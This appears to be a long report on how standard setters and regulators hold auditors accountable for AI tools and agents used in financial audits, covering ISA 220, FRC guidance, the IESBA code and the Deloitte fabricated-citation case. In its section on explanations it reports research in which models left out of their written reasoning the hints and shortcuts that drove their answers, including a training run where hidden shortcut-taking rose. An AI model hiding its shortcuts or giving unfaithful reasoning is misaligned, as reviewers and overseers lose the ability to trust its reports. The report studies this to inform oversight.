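The partner's duties come from International Standard on Auditing 220 (ISA 220). The UK version, the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 220* (2021), makes her "ultimately responsible, and therefore accountable" for meeting its requirements. She must be involved enough throughout the audit to tell whether the team's significant judgements are appropriate. She is responsible for directing and supervising the team and for the review of its work, and before signing she must determine that the evidence supports the opinion. She can assign some of this work to colleagues but keeps overall responsibility. She is not excused if the firm gives her too few staff or unsuitable software.

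These duties assume that people do the work. The standard defines the engagement team as individuals who perform audit procedures, and it counts software among the resources the firm gives them. An AI agent that tests Encore's overdue invoices is therefore a resource, while a trainee who did the same test last year was a member of the team. The partner has to make sure that someone directs and supervises the trainee and reviews the trainee's work. For the agent, her explicit duty is to make sure that the team uses it appropriately.

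That leaves a gap in the wording. ISQM 1 expects experienced staff to review the work of less experienced staff, but an agent is not staff. The partner still has to decide whether the evidence is sufficient, and she can hardly do that unless somebody has checked either the agent's output or the agent itself. But the 2021 text leaves her to work out which of these is needed, and how much of it. (The FRC's *ISA (UK) 220* (2025) page lists an edition updated in September 2025 as the current one.)

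### Why the tool can't take the blame

When the FRC published its guidance on generative and agentic AI, Mark Babington, who is in charge of regulatory standards there, said, "You can't blame it on the box." According to Scottish Financial News' *Auditors told they cannot blame AI for failures*, he held audit partners accountable, not the developers of AI systems. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) also holds audit firms accountable, and ACCA's *AI related risks in audit* interprets the rules the same way.

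In practice, a partner whose tool reported a customer payment that never happened can't defend herself by proving that the tool was faulty. She has to show why people thought the tool suited the task, how the firm had tested it, and what the team checked. The firm might be able to recover money from the tool's supplier under their contract, but that wouldn't change what the regulator expects of the auditor.

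A duty is useful only if somebody can be held to it. An audit partner needs authority from a professional or regulatory body to sign audits. She can lose that authority, as well as money and her reputation, so she has a reason to be careful before anything goes wrong. An AI tool can't be penalised in these ways, though a firm can protect later clients by withdrawing it or having its developer fix it.

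An inspector cannot question a tool the way she can question a trainee. She can ask a trainee which emails he opened and whether anyone pressed him to finish. His answers may be self-serving, but she can compare them with the file and with colleagues' memories, and he may be punished for lying. A language model will also produce an answer if someone asks why it classed a debt as sound. But unless the system kept a log of the original run, that answer is new text, not a record of what happened. The developer may also have replaced the model since then. Some of the models that Wang tested changed their estimates when a partner merely objected, so a model's answers to an inspector may be unreliable too.

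This argument holds even if a tool is more accurate than any auditor, because somebody still needs a strong reason to find out when the tool is wrong.

### Can a partner answer for thousands of steps that nobody read?

Partners have always answered for work they didn't read. ISA 220 states that a partner "need not review all audit documentation" and directs her to focus on significant matters and judgements. On a large audit, staff in another country may carry out thousands of routine checks that she never sees. But a person does each check and can tell her if something looks strange, as a member of the audit team did at F plc.

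The standard also lets a partner ordinarily rely on her firm's programme for developing and maintaining a tool that the firm has approved. She can't do so if her team's experience suggests that the tool doesn't suit this client, or if she learns from the firm or an inspection that it isn't working. She has to report such problems to the firm promptly. This division of labour seems sensible, because the firm can test a tool on hundreds of sets of accounts, which no partner could do, while she knows whether her client resembles the companies in those tests.

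The partner can rely more on the firm's testing when the firm, rather than the individual auditor, controls the tool. The FRC points out that central testing gives less confidence when auditors write their own prompts, so more review of the output may be appropriate. If the firm fixes the prompts in advance, it can answer for more of the result.

The FRC even accepts that a firm may knowingly use a tool that makes more mistakes. Suppose the present procedure misses 20% of misstatements. An AI procedure would miss only 4% if every output were correct, but the tool's errors raise that to 10%, which is still half the present rate. A partner who uses the tool answers for her choice between two imperfect procedures, and she can defend it even though she knew the tool would sometimes be wrong.

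ISA 220 holds the partner accountable for complying with its requirements. She can comply and still sign accounts that turn out to be wrong, so being accountable doesn't make her guilty of every mistake. But she needs a good reason for each group of steps she leaves unread.

The partner's harder problem is knowing which steps involved a judgement. Suppose agents take 5,000 steps in Encore's audit and get ten wrong. If she reads 50 steps at random, she has about a one in ten chance of seeing any of the ten. She would do much better to read the steps that matter most, but she may be choosing them from a summary the agents wrote. An entry such as "no dispute found" looks clerical, though it may decide whether a $400,000 debt is treated as collectable. If the agents didn't list it as a judgement, she has no particular reason to open it.

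An audit partner can meaningfully answer for steps in the AI's work that she did not read if people identified beforehand where the process involves judgement and tested the tool at those points. If she knows what the AI agents decided only from their own summary, she is accountable only in the sense that she will take the blame.

### What an outsider must be able to follow

The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 230* (2025) sets out what auditors have to write down. The file must allow an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained, and how it reached its significant judgements. The standard defines an experienced auditor as someone with practical experience and knowledge of auditing, the rules, and the client's business and industry. The definition doesn't mention computing, so a file that only a machine-learning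 specialist could follow would presumably not meet this requirement.

The audit team has to record which items it tested, who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. In the UK, it must finish assembling the audit file within 60 days of the audit report. A spoken explanation can clarify the file but can't support a conclusion on its own, so a partner can't make up for inadequate records by telling an inspector how the tool works. The standard doesn't require the team to document every judgement in an audit, since nobody could.

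Recording "who did the work" is awkward when an AI agent did it. If the audit file names only the auditor who started the agent, a reader may assume she opened the invoices herself. A clearer entry would name both her and the agent, with its version number.

In its June 2025 guidance, the FRC explains which records about an AI tool belong on the audit file and which the firm can keep centrally.

| Subject | Firm's central records | Audit file |
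|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the tool does, why the firm uses it, and the type of technology | A brief description and the tool's role in this audit |
| Suitability | Criteria for using the tool | The team's assessment against those criteria, including whether the input data was complete and accurate |
| Version | When the firm approved and retired each version | The version used, unless the software allows only the latest approved one |
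| Set-up | Choice of model, training, and sources of data | Any changes the team made, and the data or prompts it entered |
| Reliability | Governance, certification and test results | Evidence of approval, unless the firm has approved the tool for every audit |
| Results | How the firm made the tool explainable, and guidance on interpreting its output | How the team used the output to reach a conclusion or plan further work |

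The more widely a firm uses a tool, the more of the tool's documentation the FRC expects it to keep centrally. This saves hundreds of teams from copying the same description into their files, and the FRC warns that too much documentation takes time away from better uses. If the firm bought the tool, it may not be able to obtain the full development history, in which case the FRC allows it to rely on independent assurance that the tool works. The firm remains responsible for the tool, even though it may never have seen how the tool works internally.

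The FRC is less strict about tools that don't perform audit procedures, such as chatbots that answer questions about the firm's methods and tools that write first drafts of workpapers. The audit file may not need to mention these tools if an experienced auditor could follow the audit without knowing about them. That is reasonable for a chatbot but more doubtful for a drafting tool, because a draft can contain a conclusion that a reviewer may let stand. If the file doesn't mention the tool, an inspector can't use the file to find out how often auditors change the tool's drafts.

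The file may also contain the least information about the decisions that nobody reviewed. In the FRC's example of a tool that scores sales contracts for risk, the auditor records which contracts the tool selected, which risk indicators they showed, and what tests she did on them. The example doesn't include a requirement to record why the tool didn't select the others. An inspector who thinks the tool missed a contract will need the tool's logs, which the firm may not have kept.

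When auditors run a tool more than once, the FRC lets the team decide whether to document every run or only the last. But ISA 230 requires auditors to explain how they dealt with any information that contradicts their final conclusion on a significant matter. Suppose the tool rates Encore's $400,000 debt as doubtful, the auditor rewords the prompt, and the tool then rates it as sound. If the debt is significant to the audit, a file that contains only the second answer probably breaks that rule. A reviewer also couldn't tell from the file whether she had kept asking until she got the answer she wanted.

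### How far to trust an explanation

A tool's explanation can help auditors find errors that the tool did not flag. The FRC's June 2025 guidance includes an invented audit of a retailer, in which a tool looks for unusual journal entries. It flags some because their value is uncommon for entries with that description posted at that time. The team finds that the values are correct, so it suspects that similar entries the tool did not flag may be the odd ones. Those turn out to be genuine transactions with the wrong description. Without the tool's explanation, the team would have cleared the flagged entries and stopped there.

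The FRC mentions SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) as one technique for producing such explanations. SHAP estimates how much each feature contributed to a result. Suppose a tool gives an ordinary entry a score of 10 for oddness. An unusual amount alone would raise the score to 30, an unusual hour alone would raise it to 20, and both together raise it to 70. The amount adds 20 points if it is counted before the hour and 50 if it is counted after, so SHAP gives it the average, 35. The same calculation gives the hour 25, and the two add up to the full increase of 60.

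SHAP shows which inputs moved the score, but not how the model works internally or whether the score is right. The FRC defines explainability as how well people can understand a tool's behaviour, and it accepts explanations like this, which may be approximate or constructed afterwards.

Many language models write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. This text, known as a chain of thought, looks like an auditor's reasoning. The FRC's March 2026 guidance suggests that a tool could show it, with references to the information the tool considered, so that users don't misinterpret the output. This could work well for that limited purpose, since an auditor who sees that every step concerned leases is less likely to mistake the result for a summary of the whole contract.

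But the written steps may leave out what produced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, but the problem matters in auditing because last year's file contains many such hints. A model might conclude that Encore's allowance is adequate because last year's memo reached that conclusion, but justify it with three paragraphs about this year's payments and not mention the memo.

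Training can make the omissions worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have seen a great improvement, but part of the change was that the model disclosed less. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

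This was an accident during training, so it doesn't show how often a finished audit tool would hide a shortcut. But audit firms can train models further on their own data, and they might well reward tidy workpapers that reviewers accept without questions. If that reward also depends on the model's reasoning, a firm could repeat Google's mistake without noticing.

Human auditors also give reasons that they thought of afterwards. In either case, an obvious flaw in the reasoning is a good reason to doubt the conclusion, but the absence of flaws only weakly supports it. The auditor can often avoid relying on the explanation. If the model cites a bank receipt for Encore's debt, she can look for the money in the bank statement, and the receipt counts as evidence whatever made the model cite it. She can also change the input and see whether the answer changes. If it stays the same without the customer's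 complaint about faulty goods, the complaint probably had little effect, however prominently the model discussed it.

Neither check helps much with items that a tool passes over. For those, the firm still has to depend on its tests of the tool.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm gave the government a report containing AI-generated errors. The report reviewed a computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. This was consulting work, not an audit of accounts, although the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) calls it an "independent assurance review". The department had hired Deloitte under a government agreement for management advice.

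The department had approved a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing the system's code. The mistakes that became public came from a more routine use of AI. Deloitte (2025) explained in a letter to the Department of Finance that, at the end of the project, its staff had used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. A language model asked to complete a citation may invent the missing details.

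Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, noticed that a Deloitte report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations credited a law professor with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. Paoli (2025) writes in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* that it also cited other research that didn't exist and contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report and maintained that the errors didn't affect its findings. In a letter to Deloitte, the department warned that the errors risked undermining the substance and credibility of the work (*Targeted Compliance Framework*, 2025). Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000, just over a fifth of a contract originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The department published a further corrected version in February 2026.

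Deloitte gave two different accounts of its review. In its September letter, the firm said that staff had been trained to check AI output against its sources, and that its review had corrected some errors but not all. Six weeks later, in Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), the firm's chief executive in Australia wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The first account suggests that staff reviewed the work properly but still missed errors, and the second that they didn't review it properly. The firm may have learned more in between. But a client needs to know which account is right, because a firm can correct carelessness by enforcing its rules, whereas if a careful review missed invented books, the firm needs a different kind of review.

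Deloitte apologised and paid, and did not blame the developer of the model. The FRC would also hold the firm responsible in an audit, but outsiders would be much less likely to discover the error. Rudge could read the report and look for the book. Investors can read an audit opinion but not the workpapers, so an invented payment in a file might go unnoticed unless a colleague or an inspector checked it.

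### Enforcement so far

There is too little evidence on enforcement to tell whether any regulator has punished an auditor for a failure that AI contributed to. The FRC said in March 2026 that its new guidance was not a response to identified quality deficiencies. That suggests AI was not yet a major finding in UK inspections, but it doesn't rule out individual cases, in the UK or elsewhere. Inspectors also review completed audits, so they will take time to reach those in which AI agents did a substantial share of the work.

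Firms may not have been looking for such failures either. In June 2025 the FRC published a review of how the six largest firms certify new technology (FRC, 2025). According to Paoli, the regulator also warned that month that the Big Four were failing to monitor how AI and automated tools affected audit quality. A firm that doesn't monitor this is unlikely to trace a bad audit back to a tool.

Cases involving AI may also be hard to recognise. Since the standards bind people, a regulator would probably charge the auditor with gathering too little evidence or showing too little scepticism. An auditor who accepted a false payment based on a model's output would face much the same charge as one who relied on the client's finance director, and the published decision might mention the model only briefly or not at all.

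## What do standard setters and professional bodies ask of auditors who use AI?

Few of the rules that bind auditors mention AI. Standard setters wrote most of these rules to cover any technology and have put nearly everything specific to AI into guidance, which auditors can depart from without breaking a rule.

Rules and guidance often appear in the same document. In the IESBA's ethics code, paragraphs whose numbers start with R are requirements and use the word "shall", while those with an A in their numbers are application material, which explains the requirements but adds no duties. International auditing standards also contain both. Standard setters also publish separate guides and staff papers, which they call non-authoritative. An inspector can't penalise a firm merely for ignoring one of these, but may well ask what the firm did instead.

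### The ethics code

The IESBA revised its code in 2023 to address technology. According to the IESBA's *Final Pronouncement* (2023), most of the changes took effect on 15 December 2024, and the parts on independence apply to audits of financial periods beginning on or after that date. The code binds auditors only once their country or professional body adopts it. South Africa's audit regulator, the Independent Regulatory Board for Auditors (IRBA), did so in its own *Final Pronouncement* (2023), which reproduces the IESBA's text with a few marked local changes.

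The main requirement for an auditor who uses AI is a single sentence, R320.11. If she intends to use the output of technology, she "shall determine whether the use is appropriate for the intended purpose". The code has the same rule for using the work of a human expert, but the supporting material differs. With an expert, the auditor considers reputation, resources and whether the expert has to follow professional and ethical standards. No professional body can discipline a tool, so for technology the code lists other factors:

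- what the technology will do
- how far the auditor expects to rely on its output
- whether she, or an expert she can consult, can understand, use and explain it
- whether somebody has tested it for this purpose
- her past experience of it, and whether people generally accept its use for such purposes
- the firm's oversight of it, from design to updates
- the controls over who uses it and how
- the quality of the inputs, including decisions people made while using it

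The test is applied to a particular purpose, so the same model can pass for one task and fail for another. Encore's auditor could reasonably use a language model to find emails that mention faulty goods, since she will read the ones it finds and can search for others herself. Using it to decide whether the customer who owes $400,000 will pay is much harder to justify, because she would be relying on the model for the judgement itself and may have no results from testing it on that kind of decision.

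The factors are application material, and the code doesn't set an error rate above which a tool is unsuitable. An auditor could find several factors unfavourable and still decide to use the tool. But when she assesses threats to her ethical duties, she must also ask whether a reasonable and informed third party would probably reach the same conclusions, which gives an inspector some basis for challenging a lenient decision.

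Some auditors can't answer these questions, so the code also suggests that an auditor consider whether her position in the firm allows her to get the necessary information. A trainee who is given a new tool usually can't get it. She can judge whether the tool's output fits Encore, but only the firm knows how often the tool failed its tests.

The code also says that a tool a firm designed using its own expertise or judgement may create a self-review threat, the risk that people will be too easy on their own earlier work. Many of the big firms' audit platforms were designed this way. The code lists oversight within the firm, third-party assessments and regular training as factors that can affect how serious the threat is.

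### Automation bias in the code

The code lists eight biases that can affect an auditor's judgement, including automation bias and anchoring (giving too much weight to the first piece of information). The Greek teachers who corrected marks showed signs of both.

The list and the suggested remedies are both application material. The remedies are taking expert advice, consulting colleagues and training people to recognise bias. The experiments described earlier give some support to training. But the code contains no suggestion that an auditor form her own view before seeing the machine's output, and consulting a colleague helps less if the colleague has seen the same output.

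Under R120.5, the closest binding rule, an auditor must have an inquiring mind when she deals with threats to her ethical duties. The code's suggested questions include whether relevant information could be missing and whether the same facts would support another reasonable conclusion. Both are good questions to ask about an AI tool's output, and the first could help her catch omissions.

Readers disagree about how strict these provisions are. The External Reporting Board (XRB), which sets New Zealand's standards, tells auditors that "relying on opaque or unexplained outputs is not acceptable" and that they can't delegate professional responsibility to a machine. The South African text is milder, because it lists the ability to explain a technology as only one factor to consider. It also refers to explaining the technology and why it suits the purpose, which an auditor might do by describing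 how it works and how the firm tested it. Explaining why a language model gave one particular answer is far harder. If auditors had to do that every time, they could hardly use language models, so the milder reading is probably the workable one.

### Client data

The rules on confidentiality are more definite. An auditor must not use a client's confidential information for her firm's advantage unless the client has authorised it or she has a legal or professional duty or right to do so. The 2023 changes explain that the rule covers data from collection to destruction, and that firms seek authorisation for uses such as training people and developing technology.

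Suppose Encore's auditor wants to train a model on Encore's ledger to make it better at finding bad debts. When she asks for permission, the code suggests that she explain, preferably in writing, what data the firm will use, why, who will do the work, and whether anyone could identify Encore or its customers from the result. Permission to hold the data for the audit doesn't by itself cover training, even if the model would improve next year's audit.

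### Opacity, autonomy and speed

In July 2026 the IESBA's staff published *Emerging Technologies*, guidance organised around seven characteristics of new technologies: opacity, non-determinism, dependence on data, perpetual adaptivity, autonomy, scalability and speed (IESBA, 2026). The staff chose characteristics over products so that it would stay relevant as products change.

Acts Online's *IESBA Issues Ethical Guidance on Emerging Technologies for Accountants* (2026) explains the main concerns. Opaque systems are hard to verify, and so are non-deterministic ones, which can give different outputs from the same input. A system that keeps learning from data may pick up a subtle bias. Its behaviour may also change, so an audit firm's test results from March may no longer describe the tool its staff use in September.

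The combination of autonomy, scalability and speed is risky because a system that acts with little human involvement can repeat one mistake across many cases before anyone checks its work. For example, if a tool classified 600 customer debts an hour and a careful reviewer needed five minutes for each, she could check only 12 an hour, or 2% of them. The firm would need 50 reviewers to check every debt as it was classified, and would lose most of the tool's benefit.

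The guidance adds no new requirements. It says accountants remain fully accountable for work they produce with technology, and asks them to keep an inquiring mind and ensure "appropriate human oversight". In the example above, oversight could mean reading the 12 riskiest debts each hour, a random 12, or every debt over a certain size, and each method would catch different mistakes. ICAS's *IESBA issues guidance on the ethical implications of emerging technologies* acknowledges that the scale and speed of these technologies challenge human oversight. ICAEW's *Seven ways technology can challenge ethics* (2026) reports that the guidance also recommends considering how tools interact within a wider system. This is especially good advice for agentic systems.

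In a June presentation, IESBA (2026) reported its technology experts' warning that adoption of AI is outpacing professional understanding and controls, and said the effect of AI on quality and trust was still unclear. The same month, the UK and Irish accountancy bodies consulted on their own statement, CCAB's *Draft Statement to the Profession on Use of AI* (2026). The draft explicitly covers generative AI and autonomous agents, and describes the ethical risks of AI as "novel in scale, speed and opacity". It builds on the IESBA's code, so these bodies apparently think the code is sound but that their members need more help applying it to AI.

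### Encouraging technology without requiring it

In its *Technology Position Statement* (2024), the IAASB promises to facilitate and, where appropriate, encourage the use of technology through both standards and non-authoritative material. Its *Technology Position Statement Actions* (2024) lists eight actions for doing this. One of the board's stated aims was to explore principles-based requirements that would guide auditors on whether technology-enabled procedures are required. That suggests the board was at least open to the idea that auditors might sometimes have to use technology.

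In the second half of 2025, the IAASB held roundtables on how firms manage the quality of such tools. More than 240 people from six continents took part, including auditors, regulators and technology specialists, according to the IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Roundtables*. They discussed how firms use and govern the tools, and what would maintain trust in audits that rely on them. A central issue was how the quality management standards apply to the particular risks of new technologies.

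ISQM 1 and ISA 220 hold firms and partners responsible for their tools but leave much of the detail to them. In December 2025 the IAASB chose to write non-authoritative guidance rather than rewrite those standards. Its *Technology Quality Management Roundtables Feedback* (2026) explains that this would let it move faster, adapt as the technology changed and coordinate with the IESBA.

The board has been fairly quick. It published the first of four guides within a year, in November 2026, according to ISCA's *International News* (2026). This guide explains what an AI-enabled tool is, what stages it goes through, and how a firm can assess the risks. But it leaves much of the practical advice to later guides, for which the IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance* gives these planned dates:

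- before a firm releases a tool: January or February 2027
- use and oversight on an audit: April or May 2027
- monitoring a tool and fixing problems after release: July or August 2027

Many auditors will sign their opinions on 2026 accounts before the guide on oversight appears. The guides will add no requirements, so firms that already manage their AI tools well can carry on as they are, and the lack of a guide doesn't excuse careless use.

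### New drafts on risk and evidence

On 5 August 2026 the IAASB proposed revising three standards. ISA 330 covers how auditors respond to the risks they have identified, ISA 500 covers audit evidence, and ISA 520 covers analytical procedures, which compare the company's figures with what the auditor expects. Comments are due by 15 December 2026. The IAASB's *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework* includes a separate survey for investors, lenders and others who read audited accounts.

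None of the three drafts requires auditors to use technology or makes special rules for those who do. IAASB (2026) concluded that standards based on principles would last better than ones written for particular technologies. The drafts could still change AI-assisted audits considerably, as the summary in the AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) shows. (The AUASB is Australia's auditing standard setter.)

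**Evidence.** The present ISA 500 requires auditors to consider whether information is relevant and reliable. The draft revision would require them to evaluate its relevance and reliability, looking at its source and at whichever of five attributes matter for the purpose: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. To establish reliability, they would have to test the controls over the information or perform other procedures.

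The draft also treats information as audit evidence only after somebody has applied audit procedures to it. A language model's note that Encore's customer will pay would not become evidence just because it is in the audit file. It is less clear whether a tool's output is evidence when the tool itself performs the procedure, for example by matching invoices to bank receipts. A working draft of the guidance on tools, in the March meeting papers of the AUASB (2026), addresses this by having the auditor judge whether the output is relevant and reliable.

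According to the March text, the auditor may need to do more evaluation if there is a lot of information, if it is complex or unstructured, or if it comes from a company with weak controls. She may also need to do more if the output needs interpreting, is hard to trace or repeat, or conflicts with other evidence. By these criteria, a script that lists overdue invoices needs little checking, but a language model's summary of 2,000 customer emails needs a lot because the emails are unstructured, the summary involves interpretation, and a second run may produce a different summary.

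The same text says auditors may be more vulnerable to automation bias when a procedure is complex or the tool isn't transparent. It suggests, but does not require, warning the team about these situations, training people in the tool's limits, and involving experienced staff who can understand the inputs and interpret the results. The board also decided against adding specific documentation requirements to ISA 500, so an inspector would still rely on the general rule that an experienced auditor must be able to follow the file.

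The board seems to have changed its mind about fake documents while drafting. The March version removed a sentence stating that auditors need not consider the authenticity of every record. The August draft again makes clear that they needn't. This is a sensible way to limit costs, since an audit can involve millions of records. But generative AI has made convincing false invoices much easier to produce, so auditors will have to choose more carefully which records to doubt.

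The draft of ISA 520 would restrict how an auditor can use a prediction as a test. Suppose an AI tool predicts Encore's sales from delivery records. To count as a substantive analytical procedure, the prediction would have to be precise enough to detect a misstatement. The auditor would also have to set a threshold above which she investigates any difference between predicted and recorded sales. That threshold could not exceed performance materiality, which she sets below overall materiality so that small undetected errors don't add up to a material one.

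If performance materiality is $300,000 and the books show sales $900,000 above the tool's prediction, the auditor has to investigate. If the tool's predictions are typically wrong by $2 million, they aren't precise enough, though she could still use the result as a small addition to other evidence. These requirements should discourage auditors from making a tool less sensitive just to reduce false alarms. In March, the AUASB's staff suggested adding guidance that an auditor shouldn't raise the threshold for investigating differences after seeing them.

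The most contentious proposal is to remove a rule in ISA 330. The rule requires auditors to perform some substantive procedures, which test the figures themselves, on every material type of transaction, balance and disclosure, however low they think the risk is. The draft would also let auditors respond to some risks by testing the company's controls alone, provided that the inherent risk isn't towards the higher end, the risk isn't a significant one, and the controls reduce it to an acceptably low level.

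The AUASB's staff warned that this may be a problem, because risk assessments can be wrong and controls can fail. The danger is greater if a tool makes the risk assessment. Suppose a tool puts the inherent risk of a balance at 20%, and the auditor judges control risk to be 25%. With no substantive work, detection risk is 100%, and the formula gives an audit risk of 5% (20% × 25% × 100%). If the tool is wrong and the true inherent risk is 60%, audit risk is 15%. Even a substantive test that misses four in ten misstatements would reduce that to 6%. The rule that the IAASB wants to remove therefore protects against mistakes in the risk assessment, whether a person or a machine makes them.

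The IAASB argues that its standard on risk assessment is now more robust, so auditors can concentrate on the risks they have found. To balance the change, it proposes stronger documentation and new "stand-back" evaluations, in which the auditor reviews whether she has obtained enough evidence. The draft also forbids her to design procedures that favour evidence supporting the accounts or exclude evidence against them. Unlike the old rule, these safeguards depend on a person noticing that something is missing, which reviewers find hard when a tool has produced an assessment that looks complete. The AUASB's staff point out that the PCAOB's standards still require substantive testing of material items even when the risk is low, so a firm that audits companies under both sets of rules couldn't drop the tests everywhere.

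The same draft also covers AI used by the company being audited. Auditors can often test a conventional automated control a few times and assume it works the same way all year. The draft has guidance on how emerging technologies may affect that assumption. If Encore used a language model to approve credit for new customers, the auditor could infer little about the approvals in October from one correct approval in March.

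The IAASB also proposes two changes of wording. It would replace "automated tools and techniques" with "technological tools", in response to requests for clearer terms recorded in its *Technology Catalog of Issues* (2026). It would also say that substantive procedures "include" two known kinds of test, rather than "comprise" them as at present, to allow for methods not yet invented.

The board aims to approve the final standards in the fourth quarter of 2027, according to the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan 2024-2027* (2026), and it proposes an effective date at least 18 months later. On that timetable, the standards would start to apply around the middle of 2029. A company with a calendar financial year would first be audited under them for 2030, two years after EY expects agents to support every stage of its audits.

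### The United States

The PCAOB has binding rules on part of this subject. In 2024 it amended its standards to address technology-assisted analysis, which means using software to analyse information in electronic form. The amendments apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for most listed companies this year's audit is the first they cover.

If an auditor uses criteria to pick out items for investigation, she has to consider whether those items reveal a misstatement, a weakness in the company's controls or a risk she had missed. If she uses one procedure for several purposes, she has to achieve each of them. And if the company gives her electronic information from outside, such as a file of bank receipts, she has to address the possibility that the company changed it. That last rule is directly relevant to the agents in *FinancialAuditBench* that checked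 customers' debts against the client's own report of cash received.

The amendments deal mainly with items that the analysis flags and contain much less about those it doesn't. They have no separate rules for generative AI. In 2024, PCAOB staff published a short report on what firms had told them about generative AI, but it created no duties. An auditor who uses a language model to audit an American listed company therefore works mainly under general rules on evidence, supervision and documentation.

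The AICPA, whose standards cover audits of unlisted companies, published a practice aid in October 2026. Practice aids help auditors apply the existing standards and have no authority of their own.

### When the auditor's tool helps the client

In November 2026 the FRC warned in guidance that auditors can threaten their own independence by sharing AI-derived insights with the companies they audit. Auditors normally tell companies about problems they find, and the IESBA's code helps to explain when sharing insights starts to threaten independence.

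Under R400.20, an audit firm must not take on a management responsibility for a company it audits. Examples of such responsibilities include designing or monitoring the company's internal controls and deciding which recommendations to carry out. The firm may give advice to help managers do their own jobs, subject to conditions.

Suppose the auditor's tool analyses all of Encore's payments and finds 40 that were made twice. Reporting them at the end of the audit helps Encore recover its money. But if Encore likes the report and the auditor starts running the tool every month, Encore's finance team may stop looking for duplicates, and the audit firm's tool would then be one of the company's controls. At the next year end, the auditor has to judge how well Encore's controls over payments work, and those controls now include her own tool. She has a reason to judge it generously, and her firm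 may not want to lose a service the client values.

Software has always made this possible, but full-population analysis gives auditors many more findings to share, and an agent could deliver them continuously without anyone deciding to offer a new service. Having a person review each output wouldn't solve the problem, because the auditor's independence would still be at risk even if every duplicate on the list were real.

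### Where the bodies and their critics differ

Almost everyone agrees that people remain responsible. Audit regulators share this view. According to the South African Accounting Academy, IFIAR's 2026 report calls a human-led approach essential. The disagreements are about how much detail auditors need, whether standards should single out AI, and whether not using it carries a risk that auditors should have to consider.

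The IAASB's earlier attempt to revise ISA 500 drew criticism over its treatment of technology. In its 2023 response, the AUASB largely supported the draft but regretted its lack of focus on technology. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents firms that audit American listed companies, complained that the draft did more to discourage auditors from using technology, for example by warning about automation bias, than to help them use it. CAQ (2023) also made clear that it did not want the standard to require technology. The IAASB has responded with a new appendix on technological tools, which remains optional and explains when a tool may be useful before it covers the risks.

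The main argument for technology-neutral standards is that they last. A rule written in 2023 for chatbots that answer one question at a time would have suited the agents of 2026 poorly. If the IAASB takes until 2029 to bring a revision into force, a detailed rule could be out of date by the time it takes effect. Chartered Accountants Worldwide likewise argues that the ethics code doesn't need rewriting for each new tool.

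ISA 220's rules on supervising the engagement team are neutral about technology but still assume that people do the work. The IAASB could fix this without naming any product by requiring someone with suitable experience to examine either the output or the process whenever a tool makes a significant judgement. That rule would cover spreadsheets, language models and future tools.

Detailed requirements have drawbacks too. A list of required checks can become a form to fill in, and a small firm may not be able to afford tests that suit a Big Four platform. The FRC's approach falls between detailed requirements and principles alone. Its guidance offers worked examples and suggested records as possible ways to meet the existing standards. This gives firms something concrete without making it mandatory, but firms that want to do the minimum can still do so. The XRB's reading of the ethics code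 differs from the South African text, which suggests that principles alone leave a good deal of room for disagreement.

ACCA and CA ANZ argued in 2022 that the risk of not using the technology should count as well. Under the present rules, an auditor who uses an AI tool has to determine that its use is appropriate, and her firm has to show why it approved the tool. The code has no matching rule that makes her justify leaving the tool unused, even though an auditor who relies on a small sample can easily miss rare errors. She still has to obtain sufficient evidence, which may sometimes be impossible by hand. The IAASB's March text refers to such cases, where the volume of information is not practicable to analyse manually, but it "does not mandate the use of technological tools".

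The argument is right in principle, since an audit that misses a fraud harms investors whether the cause was a bad tool or the lack of a good one. If it became a rule, though, it could push firms to buy tools they can't evaluate just to avoid criticism. Applying it would also require evidence that a given tool is better than the method it replaces, and firms have published very little. A more modest rule would require firms to compare error rates whenever they choose between a tool and a manual procedure, and to keep the result. Firms would then have to defend whichever they chose by the same standard. This would be consistent with the FRC's willingness to accept an imperfect tool that misses less than the present procedure.

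| Body | Document | Date | Binding? | What it asks of the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IESBA | Technology revisions to the ethics code | In force December 2024 | Requirements bind where adopted; factors and biases are application material | Determine that using a tool's output suits the purpose; keep an inquiring mind |
| IESBA staff | *Emerging Technologies* | July 2026 | No | Stay accountable and keep appropriate oversight |
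| CCAB | Draft statement on AI | June 2026 | Draft | Manage the ethical risks of AI, including agents |
| IAASB | Guides on AI-enabled tools | November 2026 to August 2027 | No | Apply the existing quality management standards to AI |
| IAASB | Drafts of ISA 330, 500 and 520 | August 2026 | Not yet; appendix on tools would remain guidance | Evaluate reliability; investigate differences; stand back and review the evidence |
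| PCAOB | Amendments on technology-assisted analysis | Adopted 2024; apply from December 2025 | Yes | Investigate what the analysis picks out; check that electronic information is reliable |
| AICPA | Practice aid | October 2026 | No | Adds no duties to the existing standards |
| FRC | Guidance on AI and independence | November 2026 | No, but independence itself is a binding duty | Consider whether sharing AI insights with a client threatens independence |

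## How is a human in the loop meant to work on a real audit?

The fullest official answer is in the FRC's March 2026 guidance, which it describes as the first on generative and agentic AI from any audit regulator. Under the guidance, a firm first decides how confident it needs to be in a tool's output, given how auditors will use that output. It then gets that confidence from a mix of four safeguards: the design of the tool, certification before release, staff education and governance, and human review and oversight. A firm can justify less of one safeguard by having more of another, and the guidance doesn't specify how much a person must check.

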